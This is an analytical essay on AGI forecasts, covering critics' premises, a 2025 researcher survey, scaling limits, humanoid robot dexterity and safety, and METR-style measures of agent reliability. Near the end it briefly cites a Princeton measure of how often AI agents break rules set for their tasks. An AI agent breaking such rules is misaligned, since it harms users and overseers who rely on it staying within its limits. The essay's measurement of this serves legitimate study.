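Hanna and Bender reject the question of when AGI will arrive. They trace the idea of a thinking machine to Marvin Minsky's 1956 remark that human beings are a kind of very complicated machine, and argue that "AGI" now serves the purpose "AI" served before marketers overused it. In their view, the promise of AGI gives executives and politicians a reason to neglect present problems. They cite former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who played down AI's climate emissions by arguing that AGI would solve climate change, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House passed in its 2025 funding bill.

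The vagueness they criticize is real, but a careful author can remove it, as the forecasting panel's definition shows. Their political objection doesn't depend on a date, because a promise can distort public spending whether or not anyone keeps it. Evidence about model ability therefore can't support or refute that objection.

### Which premise each critic needs

The table marks a premise "yes" where the critic's conclusion would lose its main support without it.

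| Critic | No dependable check | Skill falls off away from training data | Nothing lasting learned in use | Scale is no cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No | Yes, for the physical world | No | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chollet | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sutton | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Karpathy | Yes | No | Yes | Only for about a decade |
| Sutskever | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, in high-stakes work | No | No | No |
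| Hanna and Bender | No | No | No | No |

A model that kept learning after release would remove Sutton's main objection, but Marcus could still complain that it made things up. Solving that problem would answer Marcus's complaint without addressing LeCun's, which is that the model can't predict the physical world.

Six of the eight rows depend on the claim about scale, but "scale" no longer means only training a larger network on more text, as it did in 2020. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, and the software harnesses around agents. A critic who was right that more text would not be enough may still be wrong about all of these methods combined.

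### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

In a survey of 475 researchers, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. Critics cite this figure most often. It comes from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who served on the panel behind the report, said it was "misplaced" for the industry to invest so heavily in scaling without matching efforts at understanding.

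The question was whether scaling up current AI approaches, which include more than language models, would be enough to reach AGI. It gave no date. Hassabis has said he would bet that scaling alone won't be enough, so he could have agreed with the majority and still forecast AGI in 2028. The panel's list of what systems lacked is also close to his. It includes long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

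AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of respondents were mainly academic and 19% were corporate researchers. About 20% of all respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies, so the 76% may be based on well under 475 people. Even 250 randomly chosen respondents would give a margin of error of only about five points, so a small sample would not overturn the majority. But the respondents were volunteers, and people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

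Another result in the survey supports Marcus's view. Of the respondents who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

The survey's date is a bigger problem than its sample. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). At the end of that period, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour, compared with a working week for Astra. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but it can't show what they think after the results of 2026.

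### Whether scaling itself will slow

The critics' argument would be stronger if scaling were about to slow down anyway. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made that case from the industry's own data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a model's average prediction penalty, L, fell as a power of the computing used in training, C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the penalty takes 2^20 times as much computing, roughly a million. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) contrasts the industry's excitement about this law with how little improvement it predicts for each increase in computing. Developers can reply that customers pay for what a model can do, and small drops in the penalty have brought large gains in ability.

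Ord then examined the newer methods in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Comparing two charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model, he estimated that ten times more reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting the model reason three times longer. At first, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total computing because it was a small part of training. If it takes 1% of a training run's computing, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. With longer reasoning, the developer pays for the extra computing every time someone uses the model.

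Training text is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that models could use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to Xataka. The largest models already train on a tenth of that.

Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) nevertheless concluded that by the end of the decade developers could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Electric power was the tightest limit, followed by chip supply. Epoch has also found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls by a median factor of about 50 per year across the tests it examined. That weakens Ord's point about reasoning costs for existing abilities, but the newest abilities are still expensive at first.

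So far the slowdown has not appeared in results. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, has since scored his own forecasts and other people's. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software all kept producing gains, and that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. His finding is compatible with Ord's, because progress can continue while each step costs more, as long as investors keep paying.

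Training runs can't keep growing this fast for long. Epoch's projection implies that the largest run grows about 3.7-fold a year between GPT-4 and 2030. Four more years at that pace would make it nearly 200 times larger, and Epoch already expects the 2030 run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The developers' dates for AGI, 2028 to 2030, fall before that limit. If those years pass without AGI, further progress will depend much more on new ideas, and the longer end of Sutskever's range will look more likely.

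## The cases for and against general-purpose humanoid robots this decade

Most definitions of human-level AI do not require a robot that can empty a dishwasher, but robot makers have their own reasons for thinking such a robot is near. Their argument starts from the shape of the human body, and critics' main objections concern the hands.

### One body for every job

People have built stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools to fit themselves. A robot with human proportions could use all of them, so its owner wouldn't have to rebuild the workplace around it. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted the head of Figure, a humanoid start-up, as saying that the industry can build either millions of different robots for single tasks or "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Figure plans to build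 the complete machine, teach it to handle objects as people do, and then put it to work.

The appeal of general-purpose robots is partly economic. A factory now buys a machine for one task, and often a special hand for it. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper, a robot hand with two fingers that move together and apart. The maker of one general-purpose robot could spread its design costs over every job the robot does, and a customer who closed one production line could move the robot to another.

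Elon Musk says Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, could bring in $30 trillion of revenue. Deccan Herald quotes him calling the manufacture of such robots at scale "the infinite money glitch". He also predicted that Optimus could do five times as much work in a year as a person, because it can run day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works somewhat under 2,000 of them, so a robot that matched human speed and never stopped to charge would do about five times as much work. A robot that worked at half speed and spent a quarter of the day charging would do the work of fewer than two people.

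Brooks agrees with the makers that all this depends on manipulation. If a humanoid can't use its hands roughly as well as a person, its owner still has to rearrange the work, and a cheaper machine on wheels would often be enough.

### Why the makers expect it soon

Robot makers hope to teach robots movement the way developers taught models language, by training a network on an enormous number of examples. They collect recordings of people using their hands and train a network to turn camera images into motor commands. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up, according to a press report that Brooks quotes. Figure plans to train on first-person video of people, reasoning that a robot with a human's viewpoint and joints can copy human movements directly. If so, the human form would help with training as well as with climbing stairs.

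Language models might do the planning for humanoid robots. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, says in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that AI can already string simple acts into complicated tasks. He argues that a robot will therefore be able to do the tasks once it can perform the acts reliably, and he expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Nvidia sells the chips that train robots, so he gains if others believe him. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, from November 2026, also says workable humanoids "do not look far off", but adds that robots still struggle to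 fold a bedsheet.

Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese maker, cost 593,400 yuan in 2023 and 166,400 yuan in 2025, a drop of 72%. Makers of consumer drones created a market for small, strong motors, and electric cars did the same for batteries. At about $23,000, a robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for three years would cost under $4 an hour before repairs, power and supervision. That would undercut wages in rich countries if the robot could do the work. However, an average price can also fall because a company sells more of its smaller models, which are the least able to lift heavy objects.

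The makers also expect sales to produce training data. William Shi, who heads the European business of the Shanghai company AgiBot, says every robotics company has had too little data, and that the more robots AgiBot sells, the more data they will gather. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 200,000 hours of practice daily. But customers may not want enough robots to make up such a fleet until the data has made the robots useful.

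Companies are trying to get round this by having people operate the robots. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", including a mock convenience store, where operators steer robots through tasks. The Californian start-up Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean a customer's home with a humanoid. Deccan Herald reports that when a $20,000 home robot from 1X Technologies can't manage alone, the company's staff take over remotely and teach it new tasks as they do so. Revenue from customers can cover some of the cost of collecting data before the robots work unaided. But the recordings contain only what the robot's sensors pick up and the operator can feel.

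### Recording speech, images and text, but not touch

Brooks led MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has been building humanoids since 1992. He has a stake in the debate because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, and some investors have asked him why it bothers. He thinks humanoid makers have misunderstood why learning worked so well for speech, images and language.

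He argues that in all three fields, engineers had already found a good way to capture and prepare the signal before anyone trained a network on it.

| Signal | How people already recorded it | How engineers prepare it for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphones and telephone lines | Cut it into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands |
| Images | Cameras | Arrange pixels in a grid and apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in it |
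| Text | Writing | Break it into about 50,000 kinds of token and turn each into a long list of numbers |
| Touch | No established method | No established method |

People can record and transmit speech, language and images, but nobody has a comparable way to record what a hand feels, send it somewhere else and play it back to another person. To fit more calls onto a wire, telephone engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. If the listener could follow a compressed call, the signal still held everything needed to understand speech. Writing lets a reader understand a text years after its author died, and cameras let people see a scene from far away.

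The argument continues an older dispute. Within a week of Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Brooks replied that developers were still building a good deal of human knowledge into their systems. He gave the example of image labelling, where engineers had copied the pattern detectors from research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

His point about preparation is weaker than his point about recording. Some later image models drop much of the structure he describes and learn it from more data, as Sutton would have predicted. With enough examples, a network may learn to use badly organised data, but it is much less likely to recover information the sensor never captured.

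### What a hand feels

Brooks's evidence that touch matters comes from several decades of physiology. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip in time. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

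Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts to take out a match, failed to pick up one that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long to finish. She could still see, feel with the rest of her hand, and sense the force in her muscles.

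Video shows how the fingers moved but not how hard they pressed. Recordings of a person holding a glass lightly and squeezing it almost to breaking may look identical. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, adds in Scientific American that pictures of people doing things don't give their detailed motions, because recovering three dimensions from two is very hard.

Having a person operate the robot helps less than one might expect. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says operators usually lack force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, any sense of touch, and precision better than about one to three centimetres. They can still handle towels and T-shirts, because a pinch is enough, the camera shows whether the grip is good, and a centimetre's error does no harm. Robot makers' laundry videos are therefore poor evidence that a robot can handle buttons or meet Holson's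 challenge of cleaning peanut butter off its hand.

Brooks also doubts that the networks are learning the right thing. The usual method trains a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people handle objects by following a plan made of smaller steps and adjusting it by touch as they go. A language model might be able to supply such a plan, but not the adjustments, because nobody has given it touch data.

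### The replies about touch

The match film is weaker evidence than it looks. A manipulation researcher, commenting on Brooks's essay under the name Oliver, was impressed by how fast the woman in the film adapted. After a lifetime of using touch, she found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. He expected that with more attempts she would become about as good as before. His own laboratory has soft robot hands that manipulate objects robustly without any sensing, because the material moulds itself to the object. He still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion and thought that dexterity will eventually need sensors.

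Another commenter pointed to a woman who has lived since birth without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her independence was remarkable but that her dexterity was far from what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag without seeing inside, recognising the objects by feel and pulling out the right one. This seems a fair objection to promises of a robot that can do every manual job, but it is a weak objection to a robot that only has to load a dishwasher in good light.

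A further objection is that robots could learn the same tasks as people using different senses, such as infrared, ultrasound, accelerometers or changes in electrical resistance. Brooks replied that he didn't object to any of those and was criticizing "the all vision approach using conventional RGB cameras" that Tesla and Figure had announced. That reply narrows his claim a great deal, because a company that fitted good tactile sensors to its robots would meet his main complaint about data. Deccan Herald reports that researchers propose doing this, though nobody knows yet whether the sensors will be cheap enough. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried another approach, in which a person wears a robot hand mounted parallel to their own and feels some of the forces on its joints while guiding it.

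The comparison with language models is harder for Brooks to answer. Many experts used to think a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never encountered. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too. A commenter asked whether enough video might produce dexterity in the same unexpected way. The essay contains part of an answer. Writers choose their words so that a reader who wasn't there can understand, whereas people filming their hands make no effort to show the forces involved. The commenter also noted that there is no collection of hand-movement data comparable to the internet's text. Neither point proves that video will fail. A network might learn a good deal about force from how objects bend, slip and fall, and only experiments can show how much.

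### A slow robot may still earn its keep

Robot hands don't have to be as good as human ones to be worth paying for, according to Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, whose humanoid, Digit, carries containers in warehouses. He told Deccan Herald that he disagreed with Brooks on this point. Speed may not matter much either. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work, provided its battery or a spare can keep it running.

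Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that robots trained as they are now wouldn't learn the tasks at all. That may be right for tasks that need touch, but it doesn't answer Velagapudi, who is content with the many tasks that don't need it. Brooks (2026) later conceded some of this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, where he wrote that dexterity in deployed robots might "improve markedly" over ten years and still be pathetic compared with human hands.

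He would then ask why a robot with limited hands should have a human shape. The best recent progress he has seen is in suction grippers, which now pick from jumbled piles much better than any jointed hand. A suction cup bends to fit the object, so the control problem nearly disappears. He compares this with computer chips, where special-purpose designs produced the past decade's large gains. Robots built to handle fruit, handle clothes or lift frail people could each have a large market. The makers could answer that a buyer with ten small jobs doesn't want ten robots. Who is right will depend on how many jobs one robot with mediocre hands can do.

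### What happens when it falls

Even a dexterous humanoid would have to be safe to stand next to. People walk with springy muscles and tendons that store energy from one step to the next. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and powerful electric motors, and most balance using a version of a method more than fifty years old that relies on force sensors in the soles of the feet. When a robot stumbles, its motors pump a lot of energy into the legs to keep it upright. The legs push that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the recovery works, but if it fails, the heavy metal limbs are already moving fast and may hit someone nearby.

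Size makes this much worse. Multiplying every length of a robot by s multiplies its volume and mass by s³. Brooks assumes the energy its motors must supply grows in the same proportion, so a robot 50% larger needs about 3.4 times as much and one twice as large needs eight times as much. He thinks this is why people who have stood comfortably beside half-size robots misjudge full-size ones.

The factor of eight is, if anything, low. Brooks derives it from the law that force equals mass times acceleration, but energy is force times distance, and distances grow with the robot too. For a simple fall, the energy released is

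E = m × g × h

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. Doubling the robot multiplies m by eight and h by two, so E rises sixteenfold, before counting anything the motors add. The three robots below are hypothetical.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
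| Small | 0.9 m | 9 kg | 0.45 m | About 40 joules |
| Same design, twice the size | 1.8 m | 72 kg | 0.9 m | About 635 joules |
| Full height, light build | 1.8 m | 30 kg | 0.9 m | About 265 joules |

A maker can avoid the cube law by building a lighter robot, as the last row shows, although that robot still falls with more than six times the energy of the small one. Brooks noted in January that many makers were introducing lightweight robots, and took this as a sign that they had reached the same conclusion he had. But light robots can't carry much or support an elderly person who needs help to stand, and elderly care is one of the main uses that makers promise.

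Switching the motors off doesn't solve the problem either. A reader suggested that a robot should cut the power once it detects that it is falling. Brooks answered that by then the limbs are already moving fast, "like an axe falling on you". The red stop button that safety rules require on industrial robots may even cause an accident, because a two-legged robot without power may topple onto the person who pressed it. His earlier company, Rethink Robotics, had a milder version of this problem with its two-armed factory robots and designed a circuit that braked the arms without power. He thinks something similar may be possible for legs but hasn't been invented yet.

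He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He says he was much too close to a Digit when it fell a few years ago.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility did not dispute the danger. He said the company keeps robots and people in separate work areas, as is usual for industrial robots, while it develops a humanoid that can safely leave those areas in an industrial setting. He called 24 months a conservative timetable for this, which would mean September 2027, counting from the essay. Brooks replied that he doubted it. 1X says the mechanisms in its home robot make it "uniquely safe and compliant around people". Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International told Deccan Herald that humanoids weren't inherently unsafe, but that robots entering homes, especially remotely operated ones, were "new territory".

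Keeping humanoids apart from people works in a warehouse and could allow real sales there before 2030, but it doesn't work in a kitchen or a care home. As Brooks points out, it also removes some of the reason for the human form, because the owner of a space without people could install a special-purpose machine. The human form would still have some use there, since a humanoid could work with existing shelves and move between several jobs.

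### Brooks's dates

Brooks made two forecasts in the essay, which critics often confuse. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect within decades a humanoid that can step into people's manual jobs and do them as well and more cheaply. He also wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away, or after September 2035. The second forecast is bolder, because a single profitable warehouse deployment before then could refute it. He based the ten-year figure on the fact that no laboratory had come close to demonstrating real dexterity and on his own rule about robot technology, not on his argument about touch.

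Brooks gave fuller reasons for his slow timetable in the summer of 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer. His main example is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987, and 39 years later the American leader, Waymo, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

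Robot makers can object that this history mostly predates the methods they rely on, and that progress was much faster in the last few years than in the first thirty. They can also say that a warehouse is easier to operate in than a city street. But according to Brooks's January scorecard, the head of one company has promised humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be roughly 13 million robots, about 800 times as many as manufacturers built in 2025, and better learning methods don't make it plausible.

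In the same scorecard, Brooks listed twelve things a person must overlook to believe the makers' promises, among them very slow grasping, batteries that last minutes, and reliance on remote operators. Parts of the list were already out of date. He wrote that the robots couldn't recharge themselves, but Scientific American had described a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH that swaps its own battery. He also wrote that they had demonstrated no practical work, which is hard to reconcile with Digit's work with warehouse containers. Some makers were nearly as cautious as Brooks. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

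Brooks's predictions about harder tasks have held up better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) reviewed his old forecasts on July 26, 2026. He found no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered American home with steps, and none that could repeatedly help an old person out of bed, wash them or take them to the toilet. He wrote that real homes are hard, and that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into them. Hindustan Times expects the first robots to do mainly light, low-value work, perhaps around the home. The two views are compatible if household robots do simple tasks, such as folding towels in one room, and don't have to use stairs.

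Brooks also predicted that the word "humanoid" would change meaning. He wrote that within fifteen years there would be plenty of robots called humanoids, but they would have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and mostly simple grippers or suction cups. An early example is Reflex, a two-metre-tall robot that answers the door of an industrial unit in Brooklyn. Hindustan Times describes it as a humanoid, and it has jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal.

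This change of meaning could make his ten-year forecast impossible to score. Suppose that in 2030 a warehouse profitably uses a hundred wheeled, two-armed machines with pincers, sold as humanoids. The makers would say that profitable humanoids had arrived five years earlier than Brooks thought possible. He would say that these were the wheeled machines he had predicted, and that walking robots with human hands were no closer.

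## Whether reliability is catching up with ability

Critics of language-model agents point out that small errors compound over a long job, as they do in a robot's run of grasps. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
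|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it must succeed at 99.99% of steps, or make one error in 10,000. Critics conclude that an agent can look impressive at every step and still be useless for long jobs.

### Where the arithmetic fails

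The formula assumes that no step can undo an earlier mistake, but an agent writing software can run the program, read the error message and try again. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time in half of all jobs and 98.1% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent finishes 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall.

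An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it. A failed test can reveal a bug in code, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer may get no sign of its error. The rate of uncorrected errors therefore varies by kind of work and cannot be calculated from the accuracy of single steps, so researchers have to measure how success falls as jobs get longer.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned the returns to scaling, turned the argument into a model that data could test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted by how long a person would take. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

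S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon 0.0145h, about a seventieth of h. An agent with an even chance of finishing an eight-hour task would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

The model fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later applied the same formula to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by programming. It estimated GPT-5.4's half-life at 3.8 to 5.0 hours, depending on how many groups the problems were sorted into.

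Ord also calculated how long reliability would lag behind ability. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon does so about four years after. If they double every four months, the four-year lag shrinks to about two years.

### What METR measured at 80%

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 looked bad for the developers. On METR's old set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This means METR estimated that the model had an 80% chance of completing a task only if it takes a person 27 minutes or less. Ord's formula would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the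 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

The 80% horizon then jumped to 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a METR figure reported in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. That is about seven times the Opus 4.5 figure, while the 50% horizon rose at least threefold. Some of the jump came from changes METR made to its estimates. The January 2026 revision alone raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%, according to METR. The March correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons but generally raised their 80% horizons.

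The 80% figure is also a less direct measurement than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. In a January list of its method's limitations, METR (2026) warned that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, and that a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The improvement flattens the curve, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

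Blunders on trivial tasks also widen the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the record, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to recent models' results cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The gap is real, but METR's standard curve probably exaggerates it.

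Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, thinks METR instead overestimates the 80% horizon. Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and put the leading model's 80% horizon at about 5 minutes, against METR's 42. METR's staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because it uses every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted noise in METR's estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty. Moss accepted part of the criticism and concluded that any estimate of the 80% horizon depends heavily on prior assumptions. Analysts using much the same data can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more in their estimates of the 80% horizon.

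### Whether the two horizons grow together

METR's original study put the doubling time at 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 for the 50% horizon. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. Only the 2025 figures, in which the 80% horizon hardly moved, support the argument that reliability has stalled.

Those figures may be mostly noise. When METR compared how well different curves predicted results on held-out tasks, the most accurate version gave every model the same slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that this version beat METR's standard one on nearly all of its tests. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two grow at the same rate. METR has too little data to show that one model's curve is flatter than another's.

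Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, give another reason to distrust the 2025 figures. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The 80% horizons of 15 and 27 minutes both lie in that range, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

Reliability seems to be improving as fast as ability, but from a lower starting point. If the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, it trails by two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. If it is always a tenth, it trails by about 13 months. The evidence is against critics who expect agents to stay stuck at half-hour tasks, but the gap in hours keeps widening. It was 45 minutes when the 50% horizon was one hour, and 12 hours when the 50% horizon reached 16 hours.

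### From 80% to 99%

Much useful work needs more than 80% reliability, but there is little data above that level. METR publishes no 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, and its whole set has 228. Broken tasks would also ruin the result, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

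Forecasters therefore extend the fitted curve, and the answer depends on which curve they choose. In February 2026 Ord gave up his constant failure rate after the blogger Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than h, but a lower rate on shorter ones. The table applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

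| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min |
| METR's curve, with β = 1 | 4 h | 1 h 47 min | 10 min |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 42 min | 50 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% and about seventeen at 99%. The 3 hours 6 minutes measured for Mythos Preview falls between the second and third rows, so it doesn't show which curve is right. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord compared fits of the falling-rate curve and METR's curve to real data and found a twentyfold difference at 99%. He called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

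The choice of curve matters for the industry's dates. If horizons keep doubling every four months from GPT-6 Astra's level of September 2026, models would reach 99% reliability on week-long software tasks around autumn 2028 under the constant rate and around early 2030 under the falling one.

Some statisticians doubt that the failure rate falls at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve. Among very long tasks, only the easy ones still have a good chance of success, so the average success rate declines more slowly than a single constant failure rate would predict.

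Repeated attempts can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding twice on a task equals its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the rate rises within a task, succeeding twice on the shorter task is more likely. In METR's older data, the five leading models all showed this second pattern, which is what compounding errors would produce. In the newer data, the pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute, which would produce the same pattern. Zhao concludes that METR's data can't settle the question, because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that Zhao checked it personally.

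### Running the same task again

An 80% success rate could mean that an agent has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, or that it always solves four tasks in five and always fails on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks the second agent will solve would much prefer it.

METR's data are closer to the second case. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. That share would be roughly 60% if METR's fitted success rates were right and the attempts were independent. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

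Researchers at Princeton have measured reliability directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of agent tasks. They defined twelve measures, which cover four qualities:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness:** how much success the agent keeps when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in another order, or a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
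- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules set for the task, and how much harm that does.

They found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in overall reliability, and that the leading developers' models scored about the same. This result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that unreliability would slow adoption.

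But agents can become much more useful while their reliability scores stay flat. For each task, the measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a model improves from one success in five to four in five on every task, its score is 0.36 both before and after, although its user gets four times as much finished work. The team designed the measures this way to keep reliability separate from ability.

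The predictability score has a similar weakness. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and claims 80% confidence on all of them scores 0.84 out of 1, yet the user can't tell from its confidence which results to check. The team also measures whether confidence separates successes from failures, but leaves that out of the overall score. It leaves safety out too, because an average would hide rare disasters. The tests predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so they can't show whether the results hold for the 2026 models.

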